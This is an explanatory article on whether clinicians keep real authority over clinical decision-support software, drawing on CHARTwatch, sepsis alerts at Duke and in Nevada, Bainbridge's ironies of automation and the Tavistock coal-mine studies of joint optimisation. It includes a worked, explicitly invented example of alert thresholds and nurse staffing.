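# Preserving Human Decision Authority in Automated Clinical Decision Support

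## Clinical decision support and what it means to have the final say

Clinical decision support is software that gives a health worker a prediction, ranking, alert or recommendation about a patient. Some of it applies fixed rules, and some uses statistical models fitted to past patients' records. Hospitals, clinics and emergency services use it to find inpatients who are getting worse, to sort callers and arrivals by urgency, and to suggest diagnoses and treatments. They use related software to draw up staff rosters and appointment lists.

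Hospitals usually introduce clinical decision support software with the promise that a clinician keeps the final say. RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, has a guideline that AI tools should augment clinicians, not replace them, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool*. The promise concerns decision authority, which is the recognised power to settle what is done, including the power to reject what the software proposes. An override is one use of that power, a person's decision to act against, change or set aside the software's output. Whether a clinician has this power in practice depends on details of the software and the ward, most of which can be illustrated with a single alert.

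### One alert at St. Michael's Hospital

A resident physician at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto checked on a patient early in her shift and reviewed the chart, which looked fine. A few hours later she received a high-risk alert for the same patient and called the intensive care team. In her view, the alert quite possibly saved a life, but this is an anecdote from a fundraising page, St. Michael's Foundation's *The alarm that saves lives*. The software behind the alert, CHARTwatch, is unusually well documented. In *From compute to care*, Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues (2022) describe how they built it and the steps from a blood test to an alert on a clinician's phone.

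Every hour a script pulls the list of patients on the general internal medicine ward, about 84 on an average day, with their age, sex, laboratory results and vital signs. Hospital records contain errors (one temperature in the training data was 6,932 °C), so the script trims extreme values. If a measurement is missing, the script uses the most recent one. The model's inputs also include whether staff took each measurement in the current six-hour window and how long ago they last took it. A patient's score can therefore reflect how closely staff are monitoring the patient as well as the measurements themselves.

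One model turns the measurements from each six-hour window into a number. A second combines that number with the patient's starting score and recent changes to estimate the risk of deterioration, defined as death in hospital or transfer to intensive care. In the first 19 months of use, these risk estimates had an area under the ROC curve of 0.76, which means that a randomly chosen patient who deteriorated had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not about 76% of the time.

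Someone then has to set the alert threshold, the score at which the system alerts staff by phone. Clinicians at St. Michael's said they could accept about two false alerts for each true one, and the developers chose a threshold that should have done slightly better, with 40% of alerts proving true. In use, only 27% did, or nearly three false alerts for each true one, although an alert that leads staff to rescue a patient can also count as false. Matching the threshold to what the ward can answer is a small example of joint optimisation, which means designing the work organisation and the technology together because the best setting of each depends on the other. Hundreds of other hospitals have adopted the Deterioration Index, a model from the records company Epic, but *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults* noted that the best score at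 which to trigger action remained unclear.

The message goes to the medical team's phone, which a resident usually carries, and to the phone of the charge nurse, who runs the shift. CHARTwatch then sends nothing more about that patient for 48 hours. After that, it sends another message only if the patient has left the high-risk group and entered it again. The developers set these limits to prevent alert fatigue, the habit of ignoring alarms that are too frequent or too often wrong, but in doing so they also decided what clinicians would see.

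After an alert, the hospital's protocol calls for vital signs every four hours, which a physician must order and a nurse must take. In the first months, staff did this after 65% of alerts in an average week; by early 2022 the figure was 74%. Pou-Prom and colleagues treat this percentage as a measure of adherence. The remaining quarter may include deliberate refusals, missed messages and nights when staff were too busy, and the count does not separate them.

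Patients seem to have benefited. Unity Health Toronto's *CHARTWatch AI tool reduces risk of unanticipated death in hospitalized patients* (2024) reported 26% fewer unanticipated deaths on the ward after the system was introduced. The study was not randomised. It compared general-medicine admissions before and after the introduction (13,649 in total) with 8,470 admissions to wards without alerts, according to the review *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*. CHARTwatch also went live during the COVID-19 pandemic, which changed the ward in other ways.

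A larger result came in July 2026 from RWJBarnabas, whose 11 hospitals use the Epic index. Among 23,132 high-risk patients, mortality fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas Health AI system cuts patient deaths by 18%*. The researchers credited the combination of staff education, alerts and automatic calls to the rapid response team, as Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* reported. Both studies assess people and software together, so neither isolates the effect of clinicians' freedom to disagree.

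### Triage, scheduling and advice

Triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need care and what kind they need. It determines who sees a doctor first, who gets an ambulance, and who moves to intensive care. CHARTwatch does a version of this for patients already admitted to hospital. Triage mistakes often harm patients by delaying their care, and a patient whom the software has ranked too low may never learn of the mistake.

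Scheduling software determines how many nurses work a shift and which ones, or which patient gets which appointment. Its output mostly concerns people's time, so it fits the definition of clinical decision support only loosely, but it limits how much attention any patient can get. At St. Michael's, clinical decision support informs nurse assignments, but a person makes them. Charge nurses receive the risk groups by email twice a day and use them to give the sickest patients to more experienced nurses and to avoid leaving one nurse with several high-risk patients. In *AI Comes for Nursing*, Wells and Park (2026) describe the opposite arrangement through Susan, a nurse who spends a week looking for someone on staff who can override the scheduling system and ends up working the shift she had asked not to work. Susan is a fictional composite of real nurses' experiences, so her story illustrates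 a complaint but does not show how common it is.

Advice on diagnosis or treatment, which covers what the illness is and what to give, stop or test, is the output that competes most directly with a clinician's own judgement. Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making*, call "decision support" a misnomer because most such tools give the user a finished conclusion and little help with the reasoning. Sepsis alerts combine triage and advice. They mark a patient as urgent, identify a life-threatening response to infection and can start treatment through the hospital's protocol.

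### Authority without responsibility, and the reverse

A clinician may have to answer for a decision she had no power to make. Responsibility is the duty to account for what happens to a patient. Legal liability is exposure to sanctions from a court or regulator, and it can fall on a hospital or software company as well as a clinician. Oversight means monitoring the software's performance or reviewing its output, and a person can do both without being able to change the result. A law may require oversight but leave open who can reject the result.

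The distinction matters because institutions often promise one of these things in words that suggest another. The American Medical Informatics Association's one-page guide, *AI Supports Better Decisions. Humans remain responsible*, says clinicians should use professional judgement to decide whether, when and how an output informs care, and warns that a human "check" is not enough. The title alone, however, would also fit a hospital that blamed nurses for following its protocols.

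AMIA also separates three arrangements by where the person stands:

- With a human in the loop, nothing happens until a person has approved it.
- With a human on the loop, the software acts while a person watches and can step in.
- With the human out of the loop, the software decides and acts without review.

These labels suit single decisions better than whole systems. At St. Michael's, CHARTwatch sends alerts without anyone's approval, but a physician decides on treatment, so staff are out of the loop for alerts and in the loop for treatment. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) describes automation in more detail, using four stages that designers can automate to different extents: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do and acting.

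| Stage | What CHARTwatch does | What staff do |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Pulls records every hour | Take the measurements, examine the patient |
| Analysing it | Computes a score and a risk group | Form their own view of the patient |
| Choosing | Sends an alert linked to a standard protocol | Decide whether to follow the protocol and what else to do |
| Acting | Nothing | Order and give the care |

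At RWJBarnabas the software goes further into the third stage because it calls the rapid response team by itself, though the team still chooses the treatment. Some newer products also carry out the action. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* mentions systems that are supposed to adjust a patient's oxygen flow or reorder an emergency department's queue with little human input. It also mentions a pilot in Utah in which a chatbot renews prescriptions.

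### What an override needs

A person has real power to override software only if five conditions hold. The list is a working test for the cases that follow, not an official standard.

1. The person notices the output. This is harder than it sounds when the output is silence. Of the CHARTwatch patients who died or went to intensive care, 56.5% had reached the high-risk group at some point in their stay. Nearly all the others got no further than medium risk, which appears on a list but rings no phone. A physician can reject an alert, but she has nothing to reject when none arrives.
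2. The person has independent information. Someone who sees only the score, or only the chart that produced it, can agree or guess. An examination at the bedside gives her grounds to disagree.
3. The person has time. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at Kaiser Permanente in Modesto, California, told Scientific American that roughly half the alerts from a central monitoring team are false, by his estimate, and that hospital policy makes bedside staff evaluate every one. That takes them away from patients they already know to be at high risk. Kaiser's reply was that decisions remain with care teams and that it tests and monitors its tools.
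4. The person is permitted to refuse. Permission has to reach whoever is holding the drip or the phone, and has to survive a superior's instruction to follow the protocol.
5. The person is not punished for refusing. Punishment here includes extra paperwork and a mark in performance data as well as formal discipline.

There is little evidence on whether clinicians are punished for overriding AI. TechTarget's *Nurses dissatisfied with AI implementation, feel 'watched' by AI* reports an August 2026 survey of 202 nurses by Black Book Research, a market-research firm. Only 38% felt safe overriding AI, 57% had to write extra documentation to explain exceptions, and 51% said that managers used AI-derived data in performance reviews or coaching. The sample is small, so the percentages are rough, but they suggest that nurses who are formally allowed to override AI can still face a good deal of discouragement.

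A nurse in Henderson, Nevada, was unable to override a sepsis protocol only because he lacked permission. Adam Hart was helping out in an emergency department when he was assigned an elderly woman with very low blood pressure whom the hospital's system had flagged for sepsis. The protocol called for intravenous fluids. Hart examined her, saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone, and warned that her failing kidneys could not clear the fluid, which might end up in her lungs. He had noticed the alert, had information of his own, and had time to object, but the charge nurse told him to give the fluids anyway. According to *Scientific American*, Hart refused, and a physician who overheard the argument ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding volume. The Nevadan's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back* (2025) reports a different treatment,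 a slow infusion, but also says the plan changed only when the physician intervened.

Both accounts rest on Hart's recollection, and the hospital would not discuss the case. Its spokesperson said that AI "supports, not supersedes" the judgement of care teams. That may well have been true for the physician, but the nurse who had seen the catheter could only obey or defy an order. The patient's treatment depended on who happened to be within earshot.

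### Automation bias and Bainbridge's ironies

Even with all five conditions in place, a person may still accept a wrong output. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, even when other evidence contradicts it. Sokol and colleagues attribute part of this bias to decision-support tools presenting finished conclusions, which leaves less room for independent reasoning. Experiments, including recent ones with language models, test how large the effect is among clinicians.

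An older argument is that automation can weaken a person's ability to check it. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about chemical plants and flight decks, observing that designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the rest to the operator. Usually the operator must watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Taking over demands more skill than ordinary running because something is already wrong, yet the operator has had less practice than before. Manual skill decays without use, and people can quickly retrieve only the knowledge they use often. The first generation of supervisors may cope by drawing on skills from their years of manual work, but their successors will not have had that experience.

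Vigilance studies had found that even a motivated person cannot attend for more than about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. If a company installed the computer because it decides better than the operator, the operator also has no sound basis for judging which of its decisions are wrong. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". Her remedies included having operators take manual control for part of each shift, or practise on a simulator where they could not. She concluded that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training.

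The argument applies only partly to hospitals. Nurses and physicians still examine and treat patients whether or not an alert arrives, so CHARTwatch does not turn them into control-room operators. The argument applies better where software takes over a routine task completely. At Mount Sinai in New York, an AI agent called Sofiya now calls patients before a heart procedure, and the director of the unit credits it with saving more than 200 nursing hours in five months. Denash Forbes, a nurse there for 37 years, testified to the City Council that nurses must still check its work, as Scientific American reports. A nurse who used to make the calls can probably tell when one has gone badly, but it is less clear how someone who has never made them would learn to.

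### Why keep a clinician in charge, and why doubt it

The main practical reason for clinicians to have the final say is that they know the context. Ziad Obermeyer, a health policy researcher at Berkeley, points out that models mostly analyse the electronic record, while staff can also see how a patient walks and answers questions. *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration* reports that vital signs and laboratory data are frequently delayed or inconsistently documented, and that common warning scores often detect fewer than a quarter of events. Even accurate readings can mislead when they show only a single moment. Sokol and colleagues imagine two patients, one declining and one recovering, who pass through identical readings and so receive identical predictions, though one will soon need critical care and the other is ready to go home. CHARTwatch partly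 addresses this problem by including recent changes in its score.

UC Davis Health in California tested the point less formally when it piloted BioButton, a chest sensor that tracks vital signs continuously. Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative there, says nurses noticed trouble in the sickest patients much faster than the device did. The hospital dropped it after about a year, saying the alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitoring. But bedside judgement can also miss problems, as it did when the resident in Toronto looked at her patient's chart and saw nothing wrong.

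The other reason to give clinicians the final say is accountability. A patient or a licensing board can ask a clinician why she acted as she did and hold her to the answer, which they cannot do with a risk score. This argument supports giving clinicians authority, not just responsibility, because a nurse who must follow the protocol can explain only that she followed it.

Both reasons must be weighed against the possibility that people make accurate advice worse. A right to override does not by itself make care more accurate. Suppose a yes-or-no recommendation is right for 90 patients in 100. If a clinician overrides it 20 times and catches 8 of the 10 errors, she also overturns 12 correct answers, and the total correct falls to 86. By this count, overrides help only if more than half of them correct errors. The count treats all mistakes as equal, although a needless set of vital signs does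 far less harm than fluid in the lungs of a dialysis patient.

Bainbridge cites a related 1980 study by Ephrath in which a system performed worse with computer aid than without it. The operators made the decisions themselves anyway, and checking the computer added to their workload. A more accurate computer would have helped them little, because they repeated its work whatever it advised.

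## The coal-mine studies and the method of joint optimisation

Designing the person's job and the machine together is one way to avoid the extra work that burdened Ephrath's operators. The idea came from British coal mines after the Second World War, where researchers from the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations in London saw new machinery disrupt the way miners worked. They came to treat people, their working arrangements and their tools as a single system, which they called sociotechnical. A ward with an alert system also fits that definition.

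### How the longwall divided the miners

Before mechanisation, small groups of miners dug coal by hand. Each group did the whole job on its own stretch of coal. The men picked their workmates and drew their pay as a team, as Pasmore, Winby and colleagues recount in *Reflections* (2018).

The longwall method replaced these groups with teams of 40 to 50 men on one long face. Each cycle of work took three shifts. On the first, men undercut the coal with electric machines and broke it up with explosives. On the second, fillers shovelled it onto a conveyor belt and propped the roof. On the third, pullers moved the conveyor forward while stonemen lengthened the tunnels. If one shift fell behind, the next inherited its unfinished work.

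Eric Trist, a social scientist, and Ken Bamforth, a former miner, described the consequences in a 1951 paper. Each man now had one task, and no group at the face was responsible for the whole cycle. Supervisors now had to coordinate the shifts, but they stood at the end of long, dark tunnels and could do little to intervene. Miners blamed one another for bad or late work. Trist recalled in *The evolution of socio-technical systems* (1981) that absence in the industry averaged 20% and that output failed to keep pace with mechanisation.

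Bamforth had also come across an exception at the South Yorkshire colliery where he used to work. In a new seam, the Haighmoor, the men had proposed their own staffing arrangements with the union's support. Groups swapped roles and shifts and managed themselves with little supervision. Absence was low and output was high. The regional board of the nationalised coal industry feared for its own power if such groups spread. It stopped the research and objected to any mention of the Haighmoor in the 1951 paper. It also argued that self-managing groups could never work in longwall mining, the usual method.

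### The same machinery with two kinds of team

Miners in County Durham were already doing what the board thought impossible. In *Alternative Work Organizations*, Trist, Higgin and colleagues compared two longwalls in the same seam at neighbouring pits, with the same cutting technology and set of jobs. On the conventional face, 38 men worked in 14 groups, each with one main task and its own pay. On the composite face, 41 men worked as a single team, shared their pay equally, and rotated between tasks and shifts using a system they had devised themselves.

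| | Conventional face | Composite face |
|---|---|---|
| Main tasks per man, on average | 1.0 | 3.6 |
| Time spent outside the production cycle | 32% | Under 1% |
| Shifts missed through absence | 20.0% | 8.2% |
| Cycles behind schedule after the filling shift | 69% | 5% |
| Output as a share of estimated potential | 78% | 95% |
| Weeks before the team first lost a cut of coal | 12 | 65 |

The second row explains much of the rest. Most of that 32% was extra work one group made for another. Cuttermen, paid by the yard, left some coal for the fillers to dig out. Fillers, paid by the ton, took little care over how their roof supports would affect the pullers. Nobody objected much, because the extra work earned extra pay. On the composite face, a man who left a mess left it for people who shared his wages, and quite possibly for himself on a later shift.

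The two teams also differed in who could make up for delays. A conventional group that finished early could not start the next task because it belonged to someone else. Only management could make up the lost time, usually by sending in more men. Composite miners went straight on to the next task, and under severe pressure they did the most crucial tasks first.

This changed the supervisors' job. On the conventional face, they spent much of their time handling emergencies and bargaining over a price list with 170 items, while the composite agreement had only seven. Some supervisors on the composite faces felt at first that their jobs had vanished, but most found new work in safety and in keeping supplies moving. The colliery manager said of the composite faces, "Now, I don't know that I have these faces in my pit."

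These results come from one pair of faces. Trist and colleagues said the comparison was enough to establish the direction of the effect but perhaps not its size, and that the best conventional faces probably outproduced the worst composite ones. The composite face also had thicker coal and better haulage. The output figures allow for both differences, but they depend on the researchers' estimates of what each face could have produced. Trist's 1981 summary simplifies the original data by saying that output was 25% higher on a face "similar in every respect" except work organisation.

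The groups also differed in ways other than authority. The composite miners had chosen their own team, and 42% of their possible earnings depended on shared output. Men who like each other and split a bonus might miss fewer shifts even under close supervision. Because the study compared these arrangements as a package, nobody can tell from it how much the miners' freedom to decide contributed.

A second comparison, with another composite team on the adjacent panel, came closer to isolating the effect of job rotation. Both teams had the same machinery and pay agreement, but the men on the other panel had tended to settle into fixed jobs. The rotating team regularly extracted 2 to 3 percentage points more of the available coal. When the seam deteriorated and the work became heavier, one-day absences doubled in the fixed team but hardly changed in the rotating one.

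Trist and colleagues traced this to how each team handled delays. Men in fixed jobs felt responsible for their own shift and tried to clear any backlog before it ended, while men who had worked every shift knew what each could manage and let a backlog run over two or three shifts. The rotating team also chose to rotate less when conditions were rough, so that only the most experienced men took the crucial roles. Two teams are still a very small sample, but it is harder to attribute this difference to geology or wages.

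### Why the two choices depend on each other

The Tavistock researchers first spoke of finding the best match between the social and the technical system. Fred Emery, an Australian colleague of Trist's, restated this as joint optimisation while working on a Norwegian programme to give industrial workers more say. In Trist's account, equipment follows the laws of the natural sciences, while people have purposes of their own, and neither can turn an input into an output without the other. An organisation that perfects one and leaves the other to adapt will therefore get less from the two together than it could have.

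Let P(t, w) be the performance of a workplace with technical setting t and work organisation w. If the same t were best for every w, engineers could choose the machine without consulting managers, who could then arrange the work around it. Joint optimisation matters when the best t depends on w.

The coal studies support only part of the case for joint optimisation. The work organisation varied while the machinery stayed nearly constant. The studies therefore show that the same machinery can be worked in more than one way and that the choice may matter a great deal, but not that composite teams would have needed a different machine. Testing that would require varying both the machinery and the work organisation, which is easy enough to do on paper when the technology is an alert threshold.

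### An illustration with 400 patients

The numbers here are invented. A hospital has 400 patients a day, of whom 8 will deteriorate. One nurse can review 30 alerts a day.

With a low threshold, the software detects 90% of the patients who will deteriorate and wrongly flags 15% of the others. That gives 7.2 true alerts and 58.8 false ones, or 66 in all. If the nurse picks 30 of the 66 at random, she finds on average 30/66 × 7.2, or about 3.3, of the patients who will deteriorate.

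With a high threshold, the software detects only 70% of patients with the condition but wrongly flags 5% of those without it. That gives about 25 alerts, of which 5.6 are true and 19.6 false. The nurse reviews them all and catches 5.6 patients. A second nurse doubles the number of possible reviews to 60.

| Patients caught per day | One nurse | Two nurses |
|---|---|---|
| Low threshold (66 alerts) | 3.3 | 6.5 |
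| High threshold (25 alerts) | 5.6 | 5.6 |

Suppose the hospital has one nurse and asks its data team for the best threshold. The team answers that the high one is better. A manager then asks whether a second nurse would help. She would not, because there would be nothing left for her to review. Both answers are right, but following them leaves the hospital at 5.6. It reaches 6.5 only by changing the threshold and the staffing together. A hospital that bought the software for its 90% sensitivity and kept one nurse would do worst.

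In the table's case with the low threshold and one nurse, a clinician may have final authority over all 66 alerts, but nobody opens 36 of them, and on average those 36 include about four patients who are getting worse. With the high threshold, the nurse considers every alert, but 2.4 of the 8 patients never trigger one.

A third possibility is to change the order of the work. If the alerts come with scores and wait in a list, one nurse at the low threshold could start with the highest scores. She would cover the 25 alerts that also clear the high threshold, use her last few reviews on the rest, and catch about 5.8 patients. Two nurses working this way would catch about 7. This removes most of the penalty for a low threshold, but real alerts arrive through the day, and a nurse at ten in the morning cannot know what will come in at noon. The example also assumes, generously, that nurses catch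 every deteriorating patient they review and that the sixtieth review is as careful as the first.

### Principles for dividing authority

According to *Our Evolving Heritage of STSD*, the social scientist Albert Cherns distilled the Tavistock writings into nine principles of sociotechnical design in 1976 and revised them in 1987. Five of them bear on who gets to decide.

Designers should specify what has to be achieved, in no more detail than necessary, and let the people doing the work decide as much as possible about how to do it. The Durham agreement set the pay and the range of tasks, and the team decided who did what. A sepsis protocol could likewise require a clinician to examine every flagged patient promptly and let the clinician choose the treatment. The protocol that Adam Hart encountered in Nevada also specified the fluids.

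The people closest to a problem should handle it where it arises. Tavistock writers use the term "variance" for a departure from what the designers expected. Pasmore and colleagues, whose list of classic principles draws partly on Cherns, add that someone who could have prevented a variance is the best person to deal with it, and should do so without waiting for a supervisor. In Hart's case the variance was the dialysis catheter, but only a physician could change the order.

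Information should go first to whoever must act on it. CHARTwatch does this fairly well by messaging ward staff directly. The same data can also go to managers, who will find it easier to use a count of each nurse's overrides to judge the nurse than to help the patient.

The principle closest to decision authority is that someone who has to answer for a result should have control over the means of producing it. The composite miners answered for the whole cycle, and they could move their own men around to complete it. By the same reasoning, a hospital that makes nurses evaluate every alarm should also let them decline the protocol, call for help, or get a faulty alarm changed.

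The last of the five principles is that no design is ever finished. At St. Michael's, where the alerts were less accurate than planned, someone would have the ongoing job of revisiting the threshold, ideally with the people who answer the phone. The principle also means managers can later take back the authority they have given.

These principles are working rules drawn from case studies, and they can conflict. Hospitals write detailed protocols partly because busy people forget steps, and a nurse with wide discretion may leave out an important one. Cherns's first principle permits whatever detail is necessary but includes no way to determine how much that is, so someone still has to judge which steps patients cannot safely do without.

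### Turning the principles into a procedure

In the mid-1960s, Emery and his Norwegian colleagues developed a nine-step analysis at a paper mill, to be carried out by a group of workers, technicians and supervisors. The group first scans the department and lists the operations that change the material. It identifies the key variances, those that significantly affect output, quality, costs or the burden on the people doing the work, and draws up a table of who controls each one. It then asks staff how they see their roles, looks at neighbouring departments and management's plans, and proposes a new design. The group can return to an earlier step at any point.

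In a hospital, the table of control would show which problems staff have the authority to fix and which only add to their work. A nurse can notice a missing temperature reading and fill it in. If half the alerts on a ward are false, the nurses and residents will notice first, but they usually cannot change the alert threshold.

Enid Mumford, a British researcher influenced by the Tavistock group, applied the approach to computer systems in a method called ETHICS (Effective Technical and Human Implementation of Computer-based Systems). Sawyer and Jarrahi (2013), in *Sociotechnical approaches to the study of Information Systems*, trace the method to the Tavistock belief that employees who will have to use a new system should help design it.

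In outline, a design group that includes future users takes these steps:

1. Ask why the work needs to change, and decide which parts of the organisation the new system will cover.
2. Describe how the work runs now, including its main tasks and the information they require.
3. Diagnose two sets of needs: where the work is inefficient, and where staff find their jobs unsatisfying.
4. Set objectives for efficiency and for job satisfaction, and weigh them.
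5. Draw up options for organising the work and for the technology, and compare them against both sets of objectives.
6. Design the chosen system in detail, introduce it, and evaluate it against the objectives.

Joint optimisation happens in the fifth step. For an alert system, the group would compare complete options, such as a low threshold with two nurses against a high threshold with one, and count the nurses' interruptions as well as the patients caught. A conventional software project tends to fix the threshold first and consult nurses about training afterwards, when the better combination may no longer be available.

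Tavistock ideas had reached hospitals before Mumford's method existed. In the 1950s, researchers from the institute studied a large teaching hospital that had split nursing into narrow tasks, as a factory might. They tried to introduce a ward where one group of nurses would look after one group of patients. According to Trist, doctors and administrators resisted, but integrated ward teams later took hold in Australia. At the teaching hospital, the plan's effect on other people's authority was a bigger obstacle than the equipment.

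Chris Clegg, a British organisational psychologist, revised the principles in 2000 with newer information technology in mind. His 19 principles cover how to run a design project as well as what it should produce. Clegg argued that a system's managers and users should own its design, that evaluation is essential, and that designers must deliberately allocate tasks between people and machines. He also stated that system design is a political process. Earlier accounts had described plenty of politics but mostly treated it as an obstacle to good design.

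### What the method leaves open

To optimise anything, someone has to decide what counts as better. In the illustration, moving from the high threshold with one nurse to the low threshold with two catches about 0.9 more patients a day and adds about 35 reviews. A patient's family would probably want the second nurse. A finance director might prefer to spend that nurse's salary elsewhere, and the nurses might prefer fewer interruptions on the wards they already cover. Joint optimisation can show them the trade-offs of each option, but it has no rule for weighing their goals.

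Joint optimisation also includes no rule for who decides when the people involved disagree. The composite miners had a great deal of authority over their work, but they could not decide whether they kept it. In Durham, management and the union negotiated for a year, and Trist and colleagues thought the talks might easily have failed without support from higher management. When Trist and his colleague Hugh Murray reported the results to the National Coal Board in 1958, the board did not dispute them, but it had other priorities and did not adopt the idea. In the East Midlands, where similar teams had also done well, the union negotiated special pay for the men who ran the new equipment. This broke the groups' unity, and within a year or two the conventional system was back.

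Staff may not agree among themselves either. At an American mine in the 1970s, men outside a self-managing section resented the privileges of those inside it, and the dispute split the union. A hospital has physicians, nurses and technicians with different ranks and often different employers, so a design group there is unlikely to always reach a common view. Giving power to the people who hold responsibility settles who should act on an alert, but it does much less to resolve a dispute over the number of nurses.

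The method also makes some working assumptions, the first of which is that the team will last. Only one man left the composite faces in two years, so the miners had time to learn each other's jobs and to suffer the effects of their own shortcuts. Lasting teams have been hard to achieve in other workplaces. Trist's research centre at the University of Pennsylvania studied one very large organisation that had set up 90 work teams over ten years and found that only two still existed. Layoffs had disrupted some teams, and others had faded after their founder left, however well they had performed.

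The second assumption is that roles are known. Both Durham faces had the same list of tasks, and the composite miners had qualified for most of them. When roles are known, a designer can write down who controls each problem and expect this to still be true next month. Nurses cannot rotate into a physician's job this way, because the law restricts who may prescribe.

The method also assumes that one organisation can redesign both sides. A colliery's management and union could together change the shifts, the pay and the use of the machines. A hospital controls its rota and perhaps its alert threshold, but a software company often owns the model. Designers of newer automated systems still start from joint optimisation. *Human Authority in the Age of Intelligent Systems* does so, with an autonomous mine as its example. Critics doubt that the three assumptions hold in modern health care, where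 staff, suppliers and software change at different speeds.

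## Sepsis alerts and the nurses who answer them

Sepsis is life-threatening organ dysfunction that occurs when the body's response to an infection goes wrong. It accounts for about 1.7 million adult hospital admissions a year in the United States, and each hour's delay in treatment is associated with a 4% rise in mortality, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026). It is also hard to recognise. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) points out that there is no standard way to diagnose sepsis and that specialists who review the same cases often disagree.

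Software can help because the warning sign is often a trend. A nursing leader interviewed in *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI* (Hagland, 2026) describes a heart rate that climbs from 87 to 92, then 107, then 125 over six hours. An ordinary alarm sounds only at the last reading, but a model can detect the rise and combine it with a slight fever and an old wound infection.

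Hospitals also automate sepsis detection because the federal government tracks how they treat it. Since October 2015, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, the agency that runs Medicare, has required hospitals to report how often they complete a set of treatment steps called SEP-1. Within three hours of onset, staff have to measure lactate (a blood marker of severe illness), take blood cultures and give broad-spectrum antibiotics. More steps are due by six hours. *The Effect of Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Management Bundle (SEP-1) Compliance* (Ford, 2025) notes that SEP-1 is now part of the programme that ties hospitals' Medicare payments to quality. A missed step can therefore cost a hospital money as well as harm a patient.

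### What Sepsis Watch reads and who acts on it

Duke University Hospital in North Carolina had already tried automatic alerts, without success. A pop-up appeared more than 100 times a day for some high-risk patients, and staff cancelled 86% of the notifications. A team of clinicians and data scientists then developed Sepsis Watch, designing the model and the nurses' work at the same time, much as joint optimisation recommends. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes the system, which went live in the emergency department in November 2018.

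The model uses information that stays fixed during a visit, such as age and earlier illnesses, and information that changes, such as vital signs, laboratory results and medicines given. Every hour it estimates how likely each patient is to meet the criteria for sepsis within four hours. A separate program checks every five minutes for patients who already meet the criteria.

The model also uses clinicians' actions as inputs, including whether they have given antibiotics or measured lactate, which makes its predictions more accurate but less independent of clinicians' judgment. One emergency physician complained that every order for blood cultures brought a call from Sepsis Watch an hour later. The complaint was reasonable. *Machine learning for early detection of sepsis* explains that the developers included a blood culture order in their definition of sepsis. Some alerts therefore gave physicians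 little information beyond their own suspicion of infection.

The scores go to a nurse on the rapid response team, which helps with deteriorating patients throughout the hospital. She sees each emergency patient as a coloured card on a tablet. Yellow means low risk, orange medium and red high, while black marks a patient who already meets the criteria for sepsis. A card turns red when the score passes 60%, but only about one red card in five is correct, so the score is not a literal probability. On an average day, about 14 patients met the criteria and about 7 more were at high risk. The team had agreed that one nurse should receive at most four high-risk alerts an hour, and it set the alert threshold with that limit in mind.

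For every red or black card, the nurse phones the attending physician, the senior doctor responsible for the patient. If the physician agrees that the patient needs treatment for sepsis, the nurse moves the card to a treatment list and follows each step until it is complete. If not, the nurse moves the card to a list of screened patients. The card doesn't go to either list until the two have spoken. The nurse may not diagnose or treat sepsis on her own, so the physician decides whether to treat.

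### The work nobody had planned

The design specified who would phone whom, but not how a nurse should persuade a senior doctor she had never met to worry about a patient she had never seen. *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins's 2020 study of the Duke project, uses the term "repair work" for mending working relationships that a new technology has disrupted. The rapid response nurses did most of this work at Duke.

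According to Hao, in *How an AI tool for fighting hospital deaths actually worked*, one nurse remembered thinking, "Are you kidding me? We are going to call ED attendings?" Some physicians were unhappy too. For *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020) interviewed eight of the nurses and seven emergency physicians, starting four months after the launch. The nurses said that early on, physicians had asked them who they were and whether the call had something to do with a lawsuit. The physicians worried that they could be sued if they decided against treatment and the patient turned out to have sepsis.

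The nurses found their own ways to make the calls welcome, or at least tolerable. They read the patient's chart first, which was not in the original plan, so that they could mention the cough or the antibiotics already given and show that they knew the case. They also waited until they could discuss several patients from the same part of the department in one call, avoided shift changes, and asked whether it was a good time.

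Part of the reason was that the software did not explain its scores. The developers had decided that explanations were unnecessary because sepsis treatment is much the same whatever the cause, and because doctors use laboratory tests every day without knowing how the machines work. Physicians still asked why a patient was on the list. Dina Sarro, who helped lead the nurses, says in *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*, "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm." So the nurses assembled a clinical case from the chart, though it might not match the factors behind the score. TREWS, a rival system designed at Johns Hopkins, shows clinicians some of its reasoning, according to one of its researchers in Popular Science.

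The nurse now called the doctor and advised on a possible diagnosis. This was unusual, but the doctor still decided, so Hao overstates the change by describing the calls as a complete reversal of the usual chain of command. One nurse told Sandhu and colleagues how she responded when a physician was not worried: "I don't try to argue with them. They are the physician." She added that she was only looking at a computer screen. Another thought an emergency physician would react badly if she told them to start antibiotics, because the two had no working relationship.

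This tact had drawbacks. Nurses sometimes waited for more information to appear in the record until they felt confident enough to call, although the model could already predict well in a patient's first hour. A physician resuscitating a patient might be out of reach for an hour or two. For physicians, each call was an interruption, especially annoying when they had already thought of sepsis.

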